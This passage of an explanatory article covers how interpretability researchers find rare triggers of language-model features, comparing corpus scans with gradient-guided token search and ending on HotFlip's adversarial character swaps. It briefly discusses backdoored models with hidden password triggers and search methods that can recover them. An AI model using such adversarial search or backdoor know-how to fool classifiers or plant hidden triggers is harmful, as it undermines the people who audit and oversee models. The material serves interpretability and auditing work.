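# Finding rare triggers of language-model features: input search and corpus scans

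## Features, triggers and the two ways of finding them

A feature is a quantity inside a language model whose value rises and falls with the text, and a trigger is an input that drives that value high. Most of what researchers know about features comes from running a model over a large body of text and reading the passages where the values are highest. This method works well for common triggers but badly for rare ones.

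Neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open language model, responds to phrases such as "example", "for example" and "i.e." In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) reported that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates it strongly. They found it by searching over possible inputs, and judged that finding it in text would have meant scanning a large dataset.

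### What researchers measure

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each layer then updates these lists. The list at each position as it is updated is called the residual stream, and in Pythia-12B it has 5,120 numbers. The layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later positions, so the same token produces different numbers after different preceding text. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and a feature's activation is its value at a given token.

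The simplest feature is a neuron, a single unit in one layer. A feature can also be a direction. The researcher picks a vector v with as many entries as the list of activations h and computes the product h·v, which is large when the activations point the same way as v. Any vector can serve as v. Thompson and colleagues tried random ones, while other researchers take v from a classifier they have trained to recognise some property of the text.

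SAE latents, now the most common choice, come from a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes the activations h at one position and computes a much longer list, z = f(Wh + b), where f is a simple function that sets many entries to zero. It then reconstructs h approximately as ĥ = Vz + c. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ and penalises activity in z, so that only a few entries are active on any one token. Each entry of z is a latent. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) explores an autoencoder with 36,864 latents for a single layer of SmolLM2, a small open model.

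Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. This is because a model seems to represent more properties of text than it has dimensions, so it stores them along overlapping directions that do not line up with single neurons. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) note in *ADAPT* that SAE latents tend to be cleaner, which makes them better targets for matching one description to one feature. But a researcher can measure a feature of any of these kinds even if its triggers have nothing in common that a person could name.

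### Scanning a corpus

In a corpus scan, a researcher runs the model over a collection of text to learn what an autoencoder's latents respond to, storing the value of every latent at every token. For each latent, she sorts the passages by the latent's highest value in each and keeps the top few, called the max-activating examples. She then reads them, looks for what they share, and writes a short label.

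Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each latent, scans text at roughly the usual scale. For one autoencoder with 16,384 latents, it scanned 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each (about 3.1 million tokens) from the Pile, a large public text collection. Marcílio-Jr and Eler processed 1.7 million sentences and kept 16 passages per latent, fewer than one in 100,000.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters and shortens a latent's stored passages before showing them to the reader. It ranks the passages by their highest activation, removes duplicates that differ only in capitals or spacing, and keeps at most 12. It cuts each one to the most active token and the 18 tokens on either side, then marks the peak and any neighbouring tokens that reach at least 60% of its value.

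Because each layer has tens of thousands of latents, language models now write most of the labels. Marcílio-Jr and Eler gave GPT5-mini the 16 passages, with the active token in double angle brackets, and asked for a short description beginning "This neuron captures". A typical label, for a latent of Llama-3.1-8B on Neuronpedia, is "references to dreams or dreaming". Some researchers also put documents in the prompt that activate the feature weakly or not at all, as in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In that paper, a language model then predicts from the finished label how strongly the feature will respond to further documents. This tests the label, but only on documents in the corpus.

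### Searching over inputs

The alternative is to make the trigger instead of looking for it. Researchers first did this with image networks, under the names activation maximization and feature visualization; for language models some of them say "dreaming". The survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describes the basic procedure. Start from an image x of random noise. Compute the gradient of the neuron's activation a with respect to every pixel, which gives the direction of change that would raise a fastest. Take a small step that way,

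x_new = x + ε · ∂a/∂x,

where ε is the step size, and repeat until the activation is high enough.

Nguyen and colleagues raised several objections to picking examples from an existing collection, and these also apply to text. The researcher must run a large collection through the network, and many informative inputs may still be missing from it because the space of possible inputs is vast. When a neuron responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, the picture alone does not show whether the neuron is responding to the bird or the branch. A large set of examples is also not in itself a description of the neuron. An optimiser is not limited to the inputs in a collection, and by changing one thing at a time it can also separate the effect of the bird from that of the branch. Without some constraint, however, it tends to produce unrecognisable noise that strongly activates the neuron.

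Text is harder to optimise than images because a pixel's brightness can be adjusted gradually, whereas a token can only be swapped for another token. One can optimise the embeddings as if they were pixels and then round each to the nearest real token, but *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) explains that the rounding tends to spoil the result. Trying every prompt is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁵⁶ different prompts of 12 tokens.

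Most current input searches edit the tokens directly. The researcher chooses a feature and a starting prompt, which may be random. A program makes many variants of the prompt, typically by replacing one token in each, runs the model on all of them, keeps whichever raise the feature's activation most, and repeats the process from those. After tens or hundreds of rounds, the prompt may activate the feature more than anything in the scanned text. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the algorithms behind most published results, differ mainly in how they propose variants and which ones they keep. All these searches can get stuck on a prompt that no single edit improves, so a failed search does not prove that no strong trigger exists.

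One corpus scan can serve thousands of features at once, whereas each new feature needs a new search. In *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend search for looking into individual features during development, but call it an inefficient replacement for scanning when someone wants examples for many features.

### Measuring whether a prompt reads like text

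Since a search can end in gibberish, researchers report how fluent each prompt is along with its activation. The usual measure is cross-entropy. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so for a prompt of n tokens one can take the probability p that it gave to each token actually there and average the negative logarithms:

H = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it).

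Low cross-entropy means the text is predictable. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy. For example, a cross-entropy of 4.8 is a perplexity of e^4.8, or about 121, which means that each token was on average as hard to predict as a choice among 121 equally likely tokens. Cross-entropy is high partly because a 12-token prompt gives the model little context to predict from. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token slices of the Pile and found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so 4.8 is only one standard deviation above that mean.

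There is no agreed cross-entropy threshold for calling a prompt fluent. Thompson and colleagues count a prompt below about 6 as reasonably within the range of real text. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this kind of search, accepts anything from 3 to 9. It sets a floor because very low values often come from a prompt that repeats one word. A ceiling of 9 allows about 20 times the perplexity of a ceiling of 6, though differences in models and prompt lengths may explain part of the gap. Cross-entropy is still a fairly good measure of fluency. On a subset of prompts, Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between low cross-entropy and human ratings of fluency.

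### Three things that can be rare

"Rare trigger" can refer to three situations, and the evidence for one does not automatically carry over to the others.

The Pythia-12B neuron is the best-documented case of a feature that fires often but also has a rare trigger. It fires whenever a text introduces an example, so a scan would easily fill its list of top passages. A label such as "phrases that introduce an example" would be correct but incomplete, because it would leave out the misspelling, and nothing in the list would show the omission. A larger scan could find the misspelling, since people do mistype the word, but only if somebody read far enough down the list. Much of the work on SAE latents in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama also concerns triggers that the top passages leave out. Graham and colleagues, for instance, discarded latents active on fewer than 0.001% of tokens or more than 2%, so their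 results are about features that a scan can find and how much of each feature's behaviour the scan reveals.

Some features rarely fire at all. A feature's activation density is the share of tokens on which it is active. At the 0.001% cut-off, a latent would be active on about 31 tokens in a scan of Neuronpedia's size, enough to fill a page of examples. At a hundredth of that density, the scan would most likely find nothing, but the researcher would at least see the gap because her list of examples would be empty. Search may not do much better. Cardoso and colleagues point out that the pattern behind a low-density latent might be a single vocabulary token, which makes it very hard to find.

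There is little direct evidence on this situation. Cardoso and colleagues sampled latents across a range of densities, but they score each search by dividing its activation by that of the best passage from a scan, so they cannot score a latent with no such passage. Two related lines of work help to fill the gap. One studies under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary entries absent or almost absent from a model's training data. A feature could depend on such a token without any ordinary text revealing it. The other uses backdoors. Researchers train a model to behave oddly only when a chosen trigger is present, then check whether a search can recover that trigger.

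**A token combination that occurs in no text.** The same Pythia-12B neuron responds even more strongly to "example f.ie." than to "i.e." Thompson and colleagues' forum summary, *Fluent dreaming for language models*, says the model has probably never seen this phrase in training, though nobody has shown that it is absent. If it is, no scan of existing text will find it, and only a search or a lucky guess can. The prompt in which the search placed the phrase has a cross-entropy of 8.02, nearly four standard deviations above the Pile average, but would still pass as fluent under the *ContextBench* limits. The stranger prompts for the Pythia neuron also belong in this category, as do many of the unreadable ones that searches without a fluency constraint produce for SAE latents. Unlike "exmaple", these prompts raise the question of whether a response to something nobody writes is evidence of what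 the feature does in normal use.

The situations can overlap. For example, a backdoor triggered by a long password stays inactive on ordinary text, and the password may appear only in the data used to plant the backdoor.

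## Why a corpus scan misses rare triggers

A researcher who reads a feature's top passages can miss a rare trigger because the scanned text does not contain it, or because passages with a more common trigger fill the list. A larger scan is more likely to include the rare trigger, but it also adds other passages that can take its place on the list.

### The chance that the text contains the trigger

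Suppose that a trigger makes up a fraction p of the tokens in some kind of text, and that a researcher scans N tokens of it. On average she will meet the trigger pN times. The chance that none of the N tokens is the trigger is (1 − p)^N, which for small p is very close to exp(−pN). The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

P(at least one) ≈ 1 − exp(−pN).

If a trigger occurs once in 10 million tokens, a scan of 3.1 million tokens will contain 0.31 occurrences on average and has a 27% chance of containing any. For a 95% chance of at least one, the expected number of occurrences has to be about 3, which here means scanning 30 million tokens. A scan of 500 million tokens would contain about 50 occurrences.

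The formula treats every token as an independent draw, but occurrences in real text often cluster. Someone who misspells a word once will often misspell it again a few lines later. If the trigger comes in groups of five, the 3.1 million tokens still contain 0.31 occurrences on average, but only 0.063 groups, and the chance of seeing any falls to 6%. The number of separate passages therefore matters as well as the number of tokens. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) is an Anthropic study of sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model. Its public feature pages used 100 million tokens, with only 10 taken from each passage, so the sample covered about 10 million passages.

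The amount of text scanned for public dashboards in 2026 varies almost sixtyfold. The table gives the size of five scans and the chance that each contains a trigger of a given frequency. The first entry is for a transcoder, which is similar to an autoencoder but predicts a layer's output instead of reconstructing the activations it receives.

| Dashboard | Text | Passages × tokens | Total | Chance, 1 in 10 million | Chance, 1 in 1 billion |
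|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B, cross-layer transcoder | The Pile | 16,384 × 128 | 2.1 million | 19% | 0.2% |
| Neuronpedia, Llama-3.1-8B, autoencoder | SlimPajama | 24,576 × 128 | 3.1 million | 27% | 0.3% |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B, autoencoder | The Pile | 36,864 × 128 | 4.7 million | 38% | 0.5% |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-3-27B, autoencoder | The Pile | 392,802 × 256 | 101 million | over 99.9% | 10% |
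| Neuronpedia, Gemma-3-27B-IT, autoencoder | Chat conversations | 238,145 × 512 | 122 million | over 99.9% | 11% |

The two largest scans would almost certainly contain the trigger from the worked example, but a trigger a hundred times rarer would be missing from about nine in ten scans of that size. The small scans remain in use. In 2026, Neuronpedia showed a scan of 24,576 passages for a Gemma-2-2B transcoder.

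A corpus scan also misses triggers that span more text than one passage holds. If a feature responds to a word only when some other word came 300 tokens earlier, a scan of 128-token passages cannot find that trigger, however many passages it covers.

### Common triggers fill the list

A corpus scan can miss a rare trigger even if the trigger occurs in the scanned text. Suppose a feature responds to a common phrase 100,000 times in one scan, and its activations on that phrase follow a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. If the dashboard keeps only the top 64 passages, it keeps the highest 0.064% of the common occurrences. These lie more than 3.22 standard deviations above the mean, so the cut-off is about 9.2. A rare trigger that produces an activation of 8 never appears on the dashboard. Its activation is higher than about 98% of the feature's responses to the common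 phrase, but about 2,300 common passages still rank above it.

Scanning ten times as much text would raise the cut-off to about 9.8, and about 23,000 passages with the common phrase would rank above the rare trigger. With a hundredth of the text, the common phrase would occur only 1,000 times and the cut-off would drop to about 7.5, so the trigger's activation of 8 would make the list. But a scan that small would probably not contain the trigger.

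Whether a rare trigger is crowded out depends on how strongly it activates the feature. If it produced an activation of 11, it would go to the top of the list the first time it occurred, so a larger scan would be the right way to find it. Real activations do not follow an exact normal distribution, so the cut-offs above are only illustrative.

A researcher could read further down, but few will, since Neuronpedia alone offers a search over more than 50 million latents and other vectors.

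A common remedy is to show passages from the whole range of activations, not only the top. Bricken and colleagues divide each latent's activations into intervals. To have the language model Claude 2 label a latent, they gave it 49 passages: ten from the top interval, two from each of twelve other intervals, five random ones, and ten in which the most active tokens appear in different contexts. This exposes weak but frequent responses. For example, 98% of the tokens that activated their Arabic-script latent above 5 were Arabic script, but the share was only 25% among tokens that barely activated it, which the top passages alone would not have shown.

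Sampling by level helps much less with a rare trigger, because common passages still outnumber it at the same level. In the hypothetical scan, about 6,060 occurrences of the common phrase have activations between 7.5 and 8.5. If the rare trigger occurs ten times in that range, a random sample of two passages has a 0.3% chance of including it, and a sample of 50 has an 8% chance. Grouping the passages by their most active token and reading one from each group would work better, because even a token that occurs once would get its own group. However, the list would be long for any feature that reacts a little to thousands of different tokens.

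Another way to find rare triggers is to test every token in the vocabulary instead of scanning a corpus. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses a language model to interpret SAE latents and can run this search. It inserts each token into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records how strongly the latent responds. Each token gets one such trial, however rarely it occurs in text. For one latent, the search takes about 0.59 million token positions, including follow-up trials, compared with 4.72 million for a pass over a corpus.

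Liu and colleagues found that such probing can recover activating tokens that are missing from the available corpus examples. This finding alone doesn't show why they were missing. The scanned text may not have contained them, or passages that activated the feature more strongly may have displaced them from the examples.

Probing also misses some triggers, because a trial of one token cannot reveal a trigger of several words. This may partly explain why corpus examples still gave slightly better labels overall. Liu and colleagues scored each label by whether prompts that fit it activate the latent and whether closely related prompts outside it do not. On 100 latents, revised labels scored 91.4% when they started from Neuronpedia's examples and 88.5% when they started from probing.

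### One neuron, several apparent meanings

The frequency p in the formula depends on the corpus. Sentences that open with a date are common in an encyclopedia but rare on a question-and-answer site, so two scans of equal size can find quite different top passages for the same feature.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how far this can mislead. BERT is a Google language model from 2018. It places a special marker before each sentence, and researchers often use the 768 numbers at that marker in the final layer as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of the 768 numbers as a neuron. They ran the model on four corpora:

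- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 sentences from a random part of Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

In the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. A researcher with only that corpus could reasonably have labeled the neuron as responding to song titles. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with dates and reported events such as a record contract or an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described a character taking something out, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

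To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues had people annotate lists of ten sentences. Each list held the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each list, knowing which corpus it came from but not how the sentences were chosen. They looked for any shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. A pattern counted only if at least three sentences matched it.

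| Kind of list | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Mean sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Two people usually agreed on the patterns in the top lists, but the patterns changed between corpora, with a neuron showing 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four. Random directions also did as well as neurons at producing such patterns, so a clear theme in a top-ten list is weak evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent the theme.

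Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect to three sources, and the easiest to demonstrate is the corpora themselves. BERT summarizes each sentence as 768 numbers, and each corpus occupies its own region of that space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each corpus. A simple linear classifier could identify the source corpus of most sentences from these numbers.

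To explain why a list has a theme at all, they point to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest out in some direction are therefore often neighbours and share a theme. To test this, they compared the similarities among the top ten sentences with the similarities between each of those sentences and its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus. The two sets overlapped more for lists with a pattern (a mean score of 0.026) than for lists without one (0.010). The difference was clear in the pooled data and held for Quora and the novels separately, but it was not statistically significant on the two Wikipedia corpora.

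The annotators were the remaining source of variation, because some saw patterns much more readily than others. Their averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per list.

Some neurons did track the same words in all four corpora, but most trends found in one corpus did not hold in at least one of the others. For 915 tokens that were common in all four, Bolukbasi and colleagues split the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of the neuron-token pairs within a single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce far fewer than 1.9%, since a random ordering passes in one corpus 1.7% of the time and would almost never pass in four.

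Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Their results are also a reason to keep a separate list of top activations for each dataset. When they compared a neuron's top-ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, a top-ten list from the combined corpora would have come entirely from one of them, and the second meaning would have been missed again. Each dashboard in the table of scans above uses a single collection or kind of text, so a reader cannot compare datasets from one page.

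The study is small, with five to eight neuron lists per corpus, and it covers whole-sentence summaries in an older model. SAE latents, which researchers train to be cleaner than neurons, may change less in apparent meaning from one corpus to another. But what a scan finds still depends on the corpus, because a scan of chat conversations cannot show what a latent does on court judgments.

### Features that never fire

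The features discussed so far have had a known trigger, but others never activate during an entire scan. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted such neurons in OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Neurons in OPT output exactly zero when they are inactive, so it is clear whether one has fired. Over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model never fired on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, mathematics, code, forum posts, court opinions, medical abstracts and parliamentary proceedings. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network.

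Voita and colleagues suggest that either nothing can activate these neurons or they respond to patterns too rare to appear in the 20 million tokens scanned. The second explanation is plausible because many other neurons in the same layers detect only a handful of tokens, usually variants of one word such as "weather" and "Weather". The largest model has 5,351 such detectors, which together cover more than 10,000 tokens. A detector for a token that hardly occurs in text would look dead in any ordinary scan. Voita and colleagues did not test this by feeding the model unusual tokens, so the question remains open for OPT.

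Their definition of a detector also allows for hidden triggers. A neuron qualifies if one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations, so up to 5% may come from something else, such as a rare trigger.

Whether a model has dead neurons may also depend on its architecture. The 350-million-parameter version of OPT has none. It is the only one in the family that normalises its activations after each block of a layer instead of before, and Voita and colleagues suspect this difference is responsible.

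If a feature fires on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that it never fires in a scan of N tokens is exp(−pN), which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. If it never fires in a scan of 20 million tokens, a researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fires less than once in about 7 million tokens of similar text. The limit is about once in 1 million tokens for a scan of 3.1 million, and about once in 41 million for a scan of 122 million.

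These limits are useful, but they are weaker than they may look:

- A feature that fires once in 7 million tokens is rare in a sample and routine in heavy use. Over a billion tokens it would fire about 150 times.
- The limit applies to one feature at a time. If 10,000 features all fired once in 7 million tokens, about 600 of them would stay silent on 20 million tokens by luck alone.
- It holds only for text like the scanned text. It does not cover another language or subject, and it does not cover inputs that somebody chooses on purpose, such as the password for a backdoor.
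- Tokens in the same passage are not independent, so the true limit is looser than 3/N.

A feature that never fires in a corpus scan may still fire on other text, however large the scan. A feature with a published density of zero may even have fired during the scan, because Neuronpedia rounds densities to three decimals of a percent. In a scan of 122 million tokens, a feature listed at "0.000%" may have been active on up to about 600 tokens. One latent of Gemma-3-27B-IT with that density has the label "Alpine.js, Filament, OpenAPI version", which suggests that it fires occasionally on text about web software.

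### Latents that hardly ever fire

Autoencoders themselves produce some latents that almost never fire. Bricken and colleagues plotted the distribution of latents' firing rates and often found two separate clusters. In one autoencoder, latents in the main cluster fired on about one token in 100,000, and those in the other on about one in 10 million. Even a scan of the 100 million tokens used for Anthropic's own pages would yield only about ten examples for each latent in the rarer cluster.

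These latents may not stand for rare concepts. Bricken and colleagues report that they could make sense of almost all latents in the main cluster but almost none in the rarer cluster. They concluded that the rare latents are a by-product of how the autoencoder trains and do not reflect the language model. With longer training, more of them stopped activating entirely.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, reached a different view in a replication published alongside the paper. More than half of the latents in his autoencoder fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these responded to the same direction in the model's activations, and on one input 95% of them fired together. The same direction appeared when he retrained the autoencoder from different random starting values, which suggested to him that it belongs to the model, but he could not work out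 what it represents. His cut-off is a thousand times higher than the density of Anthropic's rare cluster, and he studied a different model, so he and Anthropic may have been looking at different things. Both results are evidence against treating a low density as a sign of a rare concept.

Some rare latents also seem to have a clear meaning. As Bricken and colleagues made their autoencoders larger, they kept finding rarer latents, and they took this as a sign that even their one-layer model had more features to find.

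### Rare concepts without a latent

An autoencoder may also have no latent for a rare concept. Training minimises the average reconstruction error, and a concept that hardly occurs contributes almost nothing to that average. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites a large Anthropic autoencoder that had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as individual coffee shops. It also cites an estimate that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens might take an autoencoder with a billion latents.

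They instead train on text where the concept is more common. For physics, they used a seed of 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a public web corpus. The retrieval method converts each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the seed's. They then continued training an existing autoencoder for Gemma-2B on the retrieved text. This autoencoder reconstructed the model's activations on physics text better than one they had trained further on the whole web corpus. Retrieval by meaning also worked better than retrieval by matching keywords, especially on physics text in a different format from the seed.

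Rare concepts can still lose out within the retrieved text. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the average error over m passages, L₁ to Lₘ, with a "tilted" version:

L(t) = (1/t) · ln[(1/m) · Σ exp(t · Lᵢ)].

When t is close to zero, the loss is close to the ordinary average of the errors, and as t grows it approaches the largest error. For errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, while t = 2 gives about 4.3. A larger t therefore makes training concentrate on the passages that the autoencoder reconstructs worst, which tend to include the rare concepts. Muhamed and colleagues found that this covers more concepts but gives less precise control over each one.

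One way to check whether the specialised autoencoder captured rare concepts is to list the ten output tokens that each latent promotes most, then count how many of the rarer tokens in physics papers appear on at least one list. The autoencoder trained on retrieved text covered a clearly larger share of these tokens than the one trained on general text, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms.

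The tokens that a latent promotes are only indirect evidence about its triggers, because they need not be the tokens that activate it. Liu and colleagues compared the two for 215 Gemma-2-2B latents where they could describe both well, and the meanings differed for 70.7% of them. For example, one latent responds to tourism and promotes place names such as Malibu and Kauai.

The method also needs seed examples. A researcher who suspects that a model has unusual features for physics or toxic language can collect examples and use them to retrieve more, but she cannot do this for a misspelling she has no reason to suspect.

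## How a search over token sequences works

A typical search tests fewer than 100,000 of the roughly 2 × 10⁵⁶ possible 12-token prompts. Picking prompts at random would rarely find a strong trigger, so most current searches use the model's gradient to guess which changes to a prompt are worth testing. Early attempts used the gradient the same way as for images and mostly failed on large language models.

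### Why text resists gradient ascent

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that the word "green" can't change gradually into the word "red" the way a green pixel can gradually turn red.

If a program adjusts the embeddings freely, as it would the pixels of an image, the result may not be close to any token's embedding. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens occupies only 50,000 points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and nothing makes the optimiser stop near one of them.

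In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) measured how far freely optimised embeddings end up from those of real words. They used Imaginet, a small network trained on 566,435 image captions. One half of the network predicts the next word of a caption, and the other half predicts visual features of the scene. The average cosine similarity between an optimised embedding and the closest real word was only 0.24, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles.

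### Optimising a mixture of words

Poerner and colleagues then tried optimising a mixture of words. Each position in the prompt gets a positive weight for every word in the vocabulary. The weights at each position sum to 1, and the network receives the weighted average of the word embeddings. The weights can change gradually, so gradient ascent can optimise them. However, the best mixture may be spread over many words, and the network was not trained on such inputs.

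A method called Gumbel-softmax pushes the mixture towards a single word. It replaces the weights p with

q = softmax[(ln p + g) / τ],

where softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1, g is random noise and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that two words have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Without the noise, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.1 turns them into 0.98 and 0.02. The program starts with a high temperature, lowers it slowly, and finally takes the word with the largest weight at each position. The noise gives words with smaller weights a chance to be tried along the way.

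Poerner and colleagues tested these methods on Imaginet against a search through a large collection of similar text, using 160 randomly chosen neurons in the output layer and groups of neurons in the hidden layer. Gumbel-softmax reached higher activations than the corpus search in both halves of the network (p < 0.001 in every comparison), with gains of 16% to 43% in the seven examples they printed. Free embeddings and plain mixtures did worse than the corpus search.

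One of those examples also shows a trigger that the corpus search did not reveal. The neuron that predicts the word "race" reached 9.45 on the best five words from the corpus, "finish line at a horse". It reached 13.32 on the optimised words, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (the misspelling is in Imaginet's vocabulary). A researcher who saw only the corpus example would have concluded that the neuron was about horse racing, but it also responds to motorbikes.

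The same method was unreliable on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started each search from one of the ten sentences in a corpus that most activated the neuron, and the search could change any word to try to raise the activation further. In one successful run the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but many runs ended with a lower activation than they started with.

To see what was going wrong, they tracked the feature's activation on the mixture during each run, along with its activation when the mixture was replaced with its top-weighted tokens. Early in a run, the mixture produced high activations that the real tokens did not match. As the temperature fell and the mixture narrowed to single tokens, the two values converged, and the early gains could disappear.

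Bäuerle and Wexler found two likely causes of the search's failures by letting it change only one word. In one sentence, "hands" activated the neuron more than any other token in the vocabulary, but the search gave it a very low weight early on and could not return to it once the temperature had dropped. The search ended up choosing between three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron strongly. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but only weakly to the tokens closest to it in the embedding space, so gradient ascent had little gradient to follow towards "for".

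They also tested whether the method could work on BERT at all. They recorded a whole layer's activations on a sentence, started from a random sentence of the same length, and searched for an input that reproduced those activations. The search recovered much of the original sentence, especially from the early layers. So gradients can guide a search through BERT's inputs when the target is a whole layer, though a whole layer constrains the input far more than a single neuron does.

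### How much activation real words can reach

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) sampled 924 neurons, 77 from each of BERT's 12 layers. For each neuron, they optimised a one-word input for 5,000 steps, letting it take any value even if it matched no real word, and then measured how far the result was from language. They also tried all 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary to find the one that activated the neuron most.

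The optimised vectors produced a mean activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real tokens. The vectors were only 1.29 times as long as those of the best tokens, so their length does not explain the gap. Their average cosine similarity to the closest word was 0.124, which is lower than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15) and much lower than that between "sofa" and "couch" (0.67).

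Rounding the optimised vector to the closest word would therefore be almost arbitrary. For 99.7% of the neurons, the closest word was also not the one that activated the neuron most.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words explain single neurons poorly, because even the best word reaches an activation of only 1.28, about 3% of the possible 42.5. This comparison treats vectors that match no word as legitimate inputs, but BERT in normal use receives only the embeddings of real tokens, so no one-word text could produce an activation of 42.5. For a researcher looking for triggers in text, the relevant maximum for one-word inputs is 1.28, which they can find by trying the whole vocabulary.

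Relaxed tokens are still useful for other tasks. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) optimises a distribution over tokens to find a one-word label for a feature, such as "animal". To find triggers, most researchers now keep real tokens in the prompt throughout and use the gradient only to choose which tokens to try.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose that position i of a prompt holds token a, and that a researcher wants to know what would happen to the feature's activation f if token v replaced it. Write E_a and E_v for the two embeddings, and g_i for the gradient of f with respect to the embedding at position i. The gradient gives the change in f for a small movement in each dimension. Swapping the tokens moves the embedding by E_v − E_a, so the change in activation is approximately

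f(after) − f(before) ≈ (E_v − E_a) · g_i.

This first-order estimate treats f as linear around the current prompt. Since E_a · g_i is the same for every replacement at that position, the program can rank the replacements by E_v · g_i alone.

Cardoso and colleagues explain the same calculation in the notation most papers use. They write a token as a "one-hot" vector, a list with a 1 in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding. The gradient with respect to the vector then has one entry, E_v · g_i, for each token v in the vocabulary.

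The estimate is useful because it takes little compute. A 12-token prompt has about 600,000 possible single-token swaps. One forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give an estimate for all of them. Measuring each swap exactly would take 600,000 forward passes. Thompson and colleagues tested 76,800 prompts on Pythia-12B in about 200 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, measuring every swap exactly would take 26 minutes per search step, or more than five days for 300 steps.

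A small example shows how the estimate works and how it can fail. Suppose that embeddings have two dimensions, and that the activation depends on the embedding (x, y) at one position as f = 4x + y − x². The current token is at (1, 0), where f is 3 and the gradient is (4 − 2x, 1) = (2, 1). There are three possible replacements:

| Token | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
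| P | (2, 1) | +3 | +2 |
| Q | (4, 0) | +6 | −3 |
| R | (0, 1) | −1 | −2 |

The estimate ranks Q first, although Q is the worst of the three. At the current token, f rises with x, but it falls after x = 2, and Q lies well beyond that peak. In a real model, any swap is a long jump in embedding space, so errors like this are common.

Because the estimate can be wrong, the program uses it only to make a shortlist, then runs the model on each candidate. With a shortlist of two, it tests Q and P, measures that Q lowers the activation, and chooses P.

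The search runs exact tests only on shortlisted tokens, so it can miss a rare trigger that the gradient estimate ranks too low. If a feature responds to one unusual token and hardly at all to its neighbours in the embedding space, the gradient at some other token may not point to the trigger. The problem is worst when the feature's output is zero and stays at zero under small changes, because the gradient is then also zero and every token gets the same score. For an SAE latent, a researcher can avoid this by optimising the latent's value before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero.

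### From HotFlip to GCG

The estimate comes from research on fooling text classifiers. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to choose which character of a news story to change. In a story about Soweto, for example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched a classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

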